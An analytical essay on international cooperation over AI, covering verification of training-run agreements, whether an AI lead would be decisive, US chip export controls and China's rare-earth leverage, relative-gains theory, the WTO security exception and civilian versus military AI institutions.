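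*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests using AI as the inspector. A program would examine code and commands inside the data centre. It could reveal almost nothing except whether the developer was following the rules, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak secrets. The paper calls the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the program. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws.

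The British think tank Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without that much access, but they might need it to confirm what a training run produced.

### Military use and stolen weights

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about agreements to limit military AI. They expect a system's military purpose to be visible only in its code, if at all, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. But armies and companies will use AI in so many other things that even a small disclosure could expose weapons or products that the agreement doesn't cover. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem to remain even after governments better understand what AI can do in war, and even if both sides would gain from restraint.

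Hickey (2024) adds in *The GPT Dilemma* that foundation models make it cheaper to convert a civilian model to military use, because developers train them broadly and then adapt them to many tasks. A country with no forbidden system today might therefore have one soon.

This prediction applies their theory to a technology they didn't study. It also treats AI as one technology. It fits military use well, but it is of little use for understanding standards for X-ray software, which governments can check without seeing any code.

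Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on how states use AI instead of limits on possession, but some of these rules are easier to check than others. If governments agreed not to use AI to attack power grids, a victim would at least notice an attack, although it might struggle to prove who was responsible. A promise that a person will approve every drone strike is harder to check, because an observer can see the explosion but not whether anyone approved it. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), both Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. An army that kept its promise might lose battles to one that broke it, long before anyone could prove the violation.

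*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) also describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to very advanced AI. It suggests an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications, but its members would still need a way to tell the two apart.

Theft of model weights is hard to notice because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Arbel and Tokson think models are easier to steal than nuclear secrets, since private companies keep them in networked data centres. Threatening to steal back is a weak deterrent, because a country with the best models gains little from its rival's worse ones. It has to use some other penalty, such as sanctions.

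However, a thief may gain only a short advantage over what it could download for free. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Theft by the country that is behind also narrows the gap between the rivals. It could give the thief a decisive advantage mainly if the thief had more chips to run copies of the model. The loss is rated as large in the table because a few months might matter in a crisis and the owner can never get the secret back.

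Governments have a common interest in keeping the weights of the most dangerous models from terrorists, as Hendrycks and his colleagues stress, and neither the United States nor China would gain much by breaking an agreement to do so. Such an agreement would cost some companies business, though. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that open weights and low prices make Chinese models easier to adopt, and a ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models would remove part of that appeal.

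### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

Experts disagree about whether a leader in AI could get so far ahead that its rival could never catch up. If it could, a broken agreement on training runs would be far more dangerous for the rival.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the first mover's advantage in AI could last for years or indefinitely. In their scenario, a developer builds an AI that is a world-class AI researcher and works 100 times as fast as a person, then runs 10,000 copies. The copies design better AI, which designs still better AI, without people directing the process. Even if this "intelligence recursion" made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The leader might then invent a cyberweapon that could destroy a rival's infrastructure, a way to track the rival's nuclear submarines, or a defence against its missiles.

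A small lead could grow if research speeds up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster, and its rival reaches the same point seven months later without having learned anything from the leader. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 70 months at the old pace. If the rival then speeds up equally, it stays seven months behind, but that gap now represents almost six years of progress at the old pace. The rival can close the gap once the leader's progress slows, but the lead is dangerous if the leader can turn its advances into usable weapons before then.

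Even Hendrycks and his colleagues do not expect a leader to get that far unopposed. They think rivals would sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They propose to rely on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They consider a voluntary moratorium without verification worthless because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Verification is also a problem for the threat, because a government has to find out about a dangerous project in time and may attack a harmless one by mistake, so they also recommend inspections.

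The law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the image of a race with a finish line, arguing that knowledge of AI spreads too quickly for a leader to stay far ahead. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but disclosed little about how it had built the model. Other developers learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals also train their models on the answers of better ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

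Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute this to factories and practical manufacturing knowledge, which are harder to copy than software. They also doubt that AI doing its own research would give a country a permanent lead, because returns usually diminish and progress would still need chips and electricity. Even very advanced AI might not disarm a nuclear power, since many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an attacker could enter.

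The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how much the lead matters. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as Good Authority summarises it, uses the history of Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan to argue that a country gains lasting power more by spreading a new technology through its economy than by inventing it. Ding told the *South China Morning Post* (2026) that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the contest between the United States and China. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and observe that the United States and China have competed to develop models without a matching rush to use them recklessly.

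The gap between American and Chinese models has so far been short. Epoch AI found that since 2023 every frontier model had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A later study by the British government's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV, put the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In June 2026 a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached the top of a global ranking for writing software with little human help, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Writing software in this way is one of the skills that an intelligence recursion would need.

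Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in late 2026 differ. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might slip to as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted the scholar Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

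An average can also hide gaps in the abilities that matter most in war, because a country could be close behind in ordinary software and further behind in hacking. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but the point does not depend on his exact figure. Comparisons of released models also omit whatever laboratories have built but not released.

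The competition is close, and it also involves many developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. One failure or act of sabotage is therefore less likely to knock China out of the contest, and an agreement on training runs would have to cover many more developers.

Ding's forecast of slow diffusion is harder to check. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese were using AI in November 2025. Because China's population is much larger, this comes to about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. Microsoft says AI has spread faster than any earlier general purpose technology. But the adoption Ding has in mind is reorganising a factory or an army around AI, which is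 much harder than opening a chatbot.

The evidence up to December 2026 favours those who expect durable competition. But people still directed AI research during the period it covers, so it cannot show what would happen if AI took over that work. So far, the chance that any single training run will give a decisive advantage looks low, but it could rise quickly, and governments negotiating an agreement would have to plan for that.

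What governments believe also matters. Chan (2026) testified to the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Chatham House, by contrast, thinks China and the United States both mainly want an unmatched strategic advantage. Daley points out that a country expecting its lead to last has no reason to share warnings, since they would help its rival catch up. That applies mostly to the United States, whose 2025 AI Action Plan aims for "dominance". American officials who expect to achieve dominance could refuse an agreement on training runs even if Arbel and Tokson are right that the lead will be brief.

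## Why is trade in AI chips not treated as ordinary trade?

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. When it sells some to a Chinese cloud company, both countries gain, because the United States earns money and China gets computing power. The United States has restricted these sales since 2022, even though Lipson's reasoning suggests they should be easy to arrange, since either side would soon notice if the other failed to pay or deliver, and could survive the loss. The United States mainly worries that China will gain more from the chips than the United States gains from the money, even if the buyers keep their contracts.

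Scholars call this a concern with relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its partner. Absolute gains are what the state gains, whatever its partner gets.

### Grieco's formula

Lipson, Keohane and Axelrod assumed that each state looks only at its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, objected that this misreads realism. Under anarchy, a partner that grows faster today may be a stronger enemy later. A state therefore tries above all to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities", in a passage that Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes. Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

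U = V − k(W − V)

U is how much a state values an outcome, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it cares about the gap between the two gains. If k is zero, the state cares only about absolute gains. Grieco thought k was always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose a deal would give one state 3 and its partner 5, while each would get 1 without it. If k is the weight a state puts on the gap between its gain and its partner's, the deal is worth 3 − 2k to the first state. Having no deal is worth 1, since there would be no gap. The first state therefore refuses if k is greater than 1, even though the deal would triple its own gain. The deal is worth 5 + 2k to the partner, so the more the partner cares about the gap, the more it wants the deal.

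Whether a state accepts a deal also depends on what would happen without it, which Lieshout says Grieco neglected. Grieco wrote that a state will decline an arrangement if its partner gains more from it. Lieshout gives the example of a state that expects 25 from a deal while its partner expects 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the state would decline, but with a k of 0.7 the formula gives 0.5, which is positive. Neither the rule nor the formula accounts for how the state would fare if it refused. It might accept a very uneven alliance, for instance, if the alternative were destruction by a common enemy.

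The table keeps the same deal and changes only what the two states would get without it.

| Without the deal | Value of the deal | Value of refusing | The state refuses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets 1 | 3 − 2k | 1 | k is above 1 |
| The partner finds a poor substitute and gets 2.5 | 3 − 2k | 1 − 1.5k | k is above 4 |
| The partner finds a good substitute and gets 4 | 3 − 2k | 1 − 3k | never |

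So even a government that cares intensely about relative gains may want to trade if its rival can get nearly the same thing elsewhere. Much of the American argument about chips is over which row applies.

### When does the gap matter?

Grieco's formula doesn't explain the source of k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains. Powell's (1991) model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* leaves out k. The states in it care only about their own final payoff, but one may later be able to use its gains to attack the other.

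As a simplified example, suppose the states make the deal that gives the weaker one 3 and its partner 5, and the partner's lead would then give it a 90% chance of winning a war in which the victor takes everything. Attacking would bring the partner 7.2 on average, minus the cost of the war, while peace would bring it 5, so it attacks if war costs it less than 2.2. The weaker state could then expect at most 0.8, which is less than the 1 it would get without a deal, so it refuses to trade. If war costs more than 2.2, the partner stays at peace and the weaker state accepts its 3. Only the cost of war differs between the two cases. The gains are the same, and neither state minds inequality as such.

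A state's concern about relative gains thus has to be explained rather than assumed as a fixed preference. Miller (2024) writes in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that the old debate mistook an effect for a cause, since how much a state worries about others gaining more than it does depends on how dangerous its surroundings are. Powell (1994) writes in *Anarchy in international relations theory* that only some models need a separate term for relative gains in a state's preferences.

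In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons to care about the gap in gains. One plausible reason is the danger Fearon described, that a partner made stronger by a deal will later extort concessions.

The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that the concern weakens as the number of states grows. Suppose a state compares itself with the average of ten others. If it makes the deal that gives it 3 and its partner 5, while the other nine stay at 1, the average of the ten is 1.4, and the state has moved ahead of most of its rivals. If it refuses, the partner may make the same deal with another state, which would raise the average to 1.6 and leave the state that refused behind at 1.

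Grieco replied that Snidal had used his assumptions to avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and Snidal offered a further proof that did not rely on them. Mosher (2003) contends in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that Snidal's result depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. The question may matter less for AI than for trade in general. Many countries buy chips, but the two-state case fits AI more closely because the United States and China each measure themselves mainly against the other.

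Keohane and Martin accept that relative gains sometimes matter and argue that institutions can be more useful when they do. An institution can show its members who is gaining what and help even out the gains over time. Their example is an alliance whose members disclose their military spending and capabilities. In the chip trade, the equivalent would be telling the United States what Chinese buyers do with their computing power, which would run into the disclosure problem.

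A transfer could also close the gap. If the partner handed over 1 of its 5, each state would have 4 and k would no longer matter. But transfers work only when the gains are of the same kind. China cannot easily compensate the United States for a military advantage by paying more for the chips that provide it.

These replies narrow Lipson's claim. Economic cooperation is easier than security cooperation where states cannot turn the gains into force or the power to coerce. Where they can, a trade deal can fail even if nobody cheats, and faster detection of cheating would not prevent that. American and Chinese behaviour in 2026 fits this well. While the United States tightened its chip controls, the two governments were discussing lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods that both considered non-strategic, including farm products and consumer goods, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military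 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The leaders, the rivalry and the lack of trust were the same for both kinds of goods, but only the chips could be used to train AI models.

### From export ban to paid licence

For years the United States had let China buy advanced chips as long as American technology stayed a couple of generations ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He was putting a very high value on k, Grieco's term for how much a state cares about gaps between its own gains and its partner's.

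On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, which produce some of those machines, added their own controls the next year, after American pressure similar to that in CoCom, the Cold War group that coordinated Western limits on exports to communist countries.

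The chip limits depended on both a chip's computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China that computed as quickly but communicated more slowly. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits to cover those versions. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as further restricting China's ability to obtain technology to modernise its armed forces. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that fell below the new limits. It was poor for training models but good for running them once trained.

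China had strong leverage of its own because it refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need to make powerful magnets for cars, missiles and wind turbines. In April 2025, after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Within about two months, magnet shortages had stopped production at some car factories in the United States, Europe and Japan.

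That same month, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell even the H20 to China. In July it promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the decision was part of the agreement to restore supplies of magnets. This is issue linkage, in which a government makes a concession on one issue depend on a concession on another. American officials had presented the chip restrictions as a matter of security, and then traded one of them for supplies that American factories needed.

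In August 2025 Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the chips licensed for sale to China. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. It reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the three months to late October, 15% of which would be about $7.5 million.

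The rare-earth dispute worsened on 9 October 2025, when China added five more metals to its list and announced that foreign manufacturers would need Chinese licences for some products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, even if they sold those products outside China. It planned to review case by case exports for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. The rules closely resembled the American ones, which also cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology. Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100%.

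Three weeks later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept those from April. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Each government had found a measure that hurt the other enough to make it stop, so the episode looks like tit for tat working as Axelrod described. But the agreement only postponed the dispute, and the truce's future was still undecided after Trump and Xi met again in November 2026.

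In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip with roughly six times the computing speed of the H20, if the government received 25% of the sales. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for such chips with a case-by-case review. The rule also capped how much computing power a company could sell to China in proportion to its American sales, and required independent tests in the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff because the chips are made in Taiwan and enter the United States for these tests.

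By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved sales of 879,868 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell them, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. All three are mainly commercial internet companies, but the Pentagon has identified them as having ties to the Chinese military. Because of this integration, American officials could not license chips for China's economy without licensing some for companies they associated with its armed forces.

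### Rented chips and China's own controls

In October 2026 China proposed to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover companies that install restricted models abroad but not foreigners who use Chinese models through a website or app. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licences for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

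China's commerce ministry said that its proposed export restrictions would leave most AI technology free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The exemptions also protect the appeal of Chinese open-weight models abroad. Even so, the proposal suggests that Chinese officials think some of China's AI is worth withholding, which they might not have thought when China was further behind.

A month later the United States extended its controls to rented chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent one in Malaysia and send it work over the internet. Earlier rules applied to exports of the physical chip, which in this case never enters China. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a 132-page rule on what it called remote access. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes its main provisions:

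- It restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that serve customers from countries under American arms embargoes, a group of more than 20 that includes China.
- Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers.
- Exporters need licences to sell advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Lutnick judged that buyers there were unusually likely to pass them on.
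- Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the licences.

The rule depends on where the customer's parent company is based, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) also reports a threshold of 12 million for certain kinds of access, measured on the scale that American export rules use for computing performance. An H200 scores just under 16,000 on that scale, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, and frontier training runs use many times that number.

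The case that prompted the rule shows how slowly governments detect this kind of trade. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American officials suspected it of also sending chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police the next month. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed. The general rule came nearly a year and a half later, the week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

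Part of this delay was political. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A Commerce official had also pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In Lipson's model, a government retaliates once it discovers harm. In this case, officials hesitated to act on what they knew because they valued the rest of the trading relationship, just as Washington had been slow to confront arms control violations when doing so might upset negotiations.

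China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal trade between China and other countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The complaint is less persuasive because China had claimed a similar power over foreign products containing its rare earths the year before.

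### Should the United States sell?

Supporters of sales argue that China will have good chips whether or not Americans provide them. If Chinese developers buy from Nvidia, they keep writing software for American hardware, and Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, loses revenue it would use to develop better chips. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese earnings on research. This argument matches the last row of the table, where the partner finds a good substitute and refusing to sell only leaves the seller worse off.

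Opponents think China's substitutes are scarce and inferior. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By May 2026 his bureau had approved sales of more than four times that number. Huawei planned to increase production considerably, but its chips were less capable than the H200. On these figures, refusing the sales would have left China with much less computing power than approving them.

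Both arguments may be right over different periods. Withholding chips limits what China can train in the next few years, but it also gives Huawei more customers and more reason to catch up later. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage soon should care most about the next few years, while one that agrees with Ding that the contest will last decades has more reason to preserve Nvidia's position in the Chinese market.

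The 25% charge does little to resolve the disagreement. If the approved chips had sold for the roughly $27,000 each that Reuters reported as the H200's price for Chinese customers, they would have brought in about $24 billion, including $6 billion for the government. But Nvidia and AMD owe the charge, so unless they pass it on in higher prices, it only moves money from American companies to the American treasury. The total American gain stays the same, and China gets as much computing power as it would without the charge.

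The US government has not applied a consistent standard either. In July 2025 Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by saying China would get only America's fourth-best chip. Five months later Trump approved the H200, which AsiaOne describes as Nvidia's second tier, though China's armed forces had not become less threatening. Concern about relative gains explains why the United States treats chips differently from soybeans, but bargaining over rare earths and lobbying by chipmakers probably better explain when it has loosened the rules.

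Evidence about Chinese demand is contradictory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, and in January that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let them in. In July 2026 Kessler testified that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) mentions continued scrutiny in Washington and Beijing. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still had approvals. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind.

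Chinese companies probably still wanted the H200, since they would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia if they had enough good ones at home. Sales were probably low because their government held them back, to protect Huawei's market and avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. If so, China was also turning down a trade that would have benefited both countries.

### Trade as a weapon

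*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains a different worry from Grieco's, the fear of being cut off. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers save money by connecting through the same few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. Earlier writers had often expected trade to restrain governments because each side would suffer if it stopped, but Farrell and Newman observe that economic networks are rarely that balanced.

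A state that controls the hub of a network can use it against other states in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that a guard can see every cell. Or it can shut a rival out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian organisation whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to sell oil.

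AI chips pass through several hubs of this kind. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced ones. Each stage uses American technology, which gives Washington the legal basis to control sales between foreign companies. The export ban uses the chokepoint effect. The November 2026 rule also uses the panopticon effect, by requiring foreign data centres to identify their customers.

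China's control of rare earths is also a chokepoint, and in 2025 it was at least as effective as the one on AI chips. Rare earths are cheap and their total trade is small, but a factory cannot finish a car if it lacks a rare-earth magnet worth a few dollars. A product's value is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its supplier can do by withholding it.

This weakens Lipson's contrast. Years of successful trade can leave a state dependent on a single supplier, so it stands to lose more from being cheated even while everyone keeps the agreement. A country can reduce the danger by holding stocks or finding other suppliers, but it then gives up some of the efficiency that made the trade worthwhile. Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States did not want to separate its economy from China's and only needed to "de-risk".

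Using a chokepoint also weakens it over time. Each American restriction has given China another reason to make its own chips, and China's rare-earth controls led other governments to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. But replacements take years to develop, and until they are ready, the United States and China can do each other serious economic harm. In 2025 this made both willing to negotiate.

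### What trade law allows

World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members from banning or limiting exports. But Article XXI of the GATT, which is still part of those rules, contains an exception for national security. It allows a member to take any action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or other goods that supply a military "directly or indirectly", or is taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

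The words "it considers" suggest that each government can judge for itself, and the United States has always read them that way. For 70 years no WTO or GATT panel ruled on the question. Then Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its exports to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which normally crossed Russian territory. In April 2019 the panel found for Russia because the two countries had been in an armed conflict since 2014. But it decided that it had the power to review the case.

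Under this ruling, judges decide for themselves whether a war or emergency exists. A government may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be at least plausibly connected to those interests. The more obvious the emergency, the less the government has to explain. The panel also said that ordinary political or economic disagreements between members are not emergencies.

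In December 2022 other panels applied this reasoning to the American tariffs on steel and aluminium and found no emergency serious enough to justify them. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed, but the appeals cannot be heard because it had left the Appellate Body without judges.

That same month China complained to the WTO about the October 2022 chip controls, and the United States answered that the WTO could not resolve questions of national security. The complaint has not led to a ruling. If a panel heard it, the clause about supplying a military establishment would probably give the United States its best defence. The Pentagon's list of companies with military ties would help, and the word "indirectly" makes the clause broad. The paid licences would be harder to defend, because Washington would have to explain why a chip that threatened its essential security in November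 2025 could be sold in December in return for a quarter of the price. Renting a chip is a service, so the 2026 limits on remote access would fall mainly under the WTO's agreement on services, which has an almost identical exception.

The security exception affects how a government can defend export restrictions, as China's limits on rare earths show. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export quotas and duties on rare earths at the World Trade Organization. China argued that it was conserving a natural resource and limiting pollution from mining. It lost the case in 2014 and removed the quotas and duties the next year. When it restricted rare earth exports again in 2025, it cited national security.

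## Have institutions got further with civilian AI than with military AI?

Trade law has a national security exception that a government can invoke to set a rule aside. Governments writing rules for AI have often gone further and excluded military or security uses from the start. They have mostly discussed military AI in separate forums. By December 2026 they had made more agreements on civilian AI than on military AI and built more permanent organisations around them. Only civilian agreements had become treaties, and none of those treaties placed a specific duty on both the United States and China.

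The main civilian agreements are these:

| Agreement | Members | Legal force | Main duty | Monitoring | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles (2019) | Nearly 50 governments; the US but not China | Not binding | Promote trustworthy AI | Surveys of national policy | Lawmakers have copied the definition of AI |
| G7 code and reporting framework (2023–2025) | The G7 and the EU; the US but not China | Voluntary | Companies describe how they manage risks | Companies' own reports | Some companies have published reports |
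| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (2020) | A few Pacific and Asian countries; neither the US nor China | Binding, but weakly worded on AI | Try to promote ethical frameworks | None specific to AI | None documented |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | Not binding | Discuss AI and review the science | None of compliance | Too early to tell |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | The US and the EU have signed; China has not | Binding after five ratifications; none by August 2026 | Protect human rights when using AI | Members report to one another | None yet |
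| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Not binding | Spread the benefits of AI | None | None documented |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 38 founding members; China but not the US | Binding after three ratifications; China's was the first, in November 2026 | Pay contributions and cooperate on access, skills and standards | No inspections | Too early to tell |

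The military agreements and talks look like this:

| Agreement or talks | Members | Legal force | Main duty | Monitoring | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits (2023–2026) | About 60 countries in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 35 in 2026; by then neither the US nor China | Not binding | Keep people responsible for AI weapons and test them | None | None documented |
| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | 58 countries by late 2024; the US but not China | Not binding | Review weapons legally, supervise them and be able to switch them off | Voluntary exchanges | Little; the US already had similar rules |
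| UN resolutions on military AI (2024–2025) | All UN members can vote | Not binding | Exchange views | None | None documented |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | 128 countries, including the US and China | No agreed rules; talks continue until 2028 | None yet | None | None documented |

### Civilian agreements

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly rich democracies that compare policies and set common standards. China has not adopted the OECD's AI principles, although it endorsed a version that the G20, a forum of large economies, agreed the same year. The principles have clearly influenced lawmakers, since both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention define an AI system in nearly the OECD's words. A common definition helps companies sell one product in several countries, but it doesn't show that any government now restricts anything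 it would otherwise have allowed.

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, in which participating companies publicly describe how they look for dangerous abilities, protect their systems and respond to incidents. About 20 organisations reported in the first year, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. No other arrangement in the tables gives outsiders regular accounts of what individual developers do. However, the companies write these accounts themselves, no inspector checks them, and a company can report practices it had before the code existed.

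Trade negotiators have included AI in treaties that are already in force. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined later. Members "shall endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI, which only requires them to try, so a government could hardly break this promise.

Negotiators have agreed much firmer rules to protect companies' secrets. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, has an enforceable rule that bars each country from demanding a foreign company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling software in its market. Regulators can still require the code for a specific investigation, but they cannot insist on examining all foreign software before it goes on sale.

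The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and limited both to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts summarise research without prescribing policy. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI governance, first met in July. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty on AI. If governments come to share an assessment of the risks, the initiatives could still make expectations steadier, which Lipson thought important. But the panel has no authority to find out what a particular government or company is doing.

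Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. At the previous summit, in Paris a year earlier, China had signed the declaration but the United States had refused. The New Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and it sets no limit that a government could secretly exceed. One of its voluntary initiatives is a shared collection of AI projects that worked in one country and might work in another.

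### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a similar purpose and a more formal structure. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). They included twelve Asian and ten African countries, Russia, Brazil and Cuba (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Two more countries had to ratify the agreement before it could take effect.

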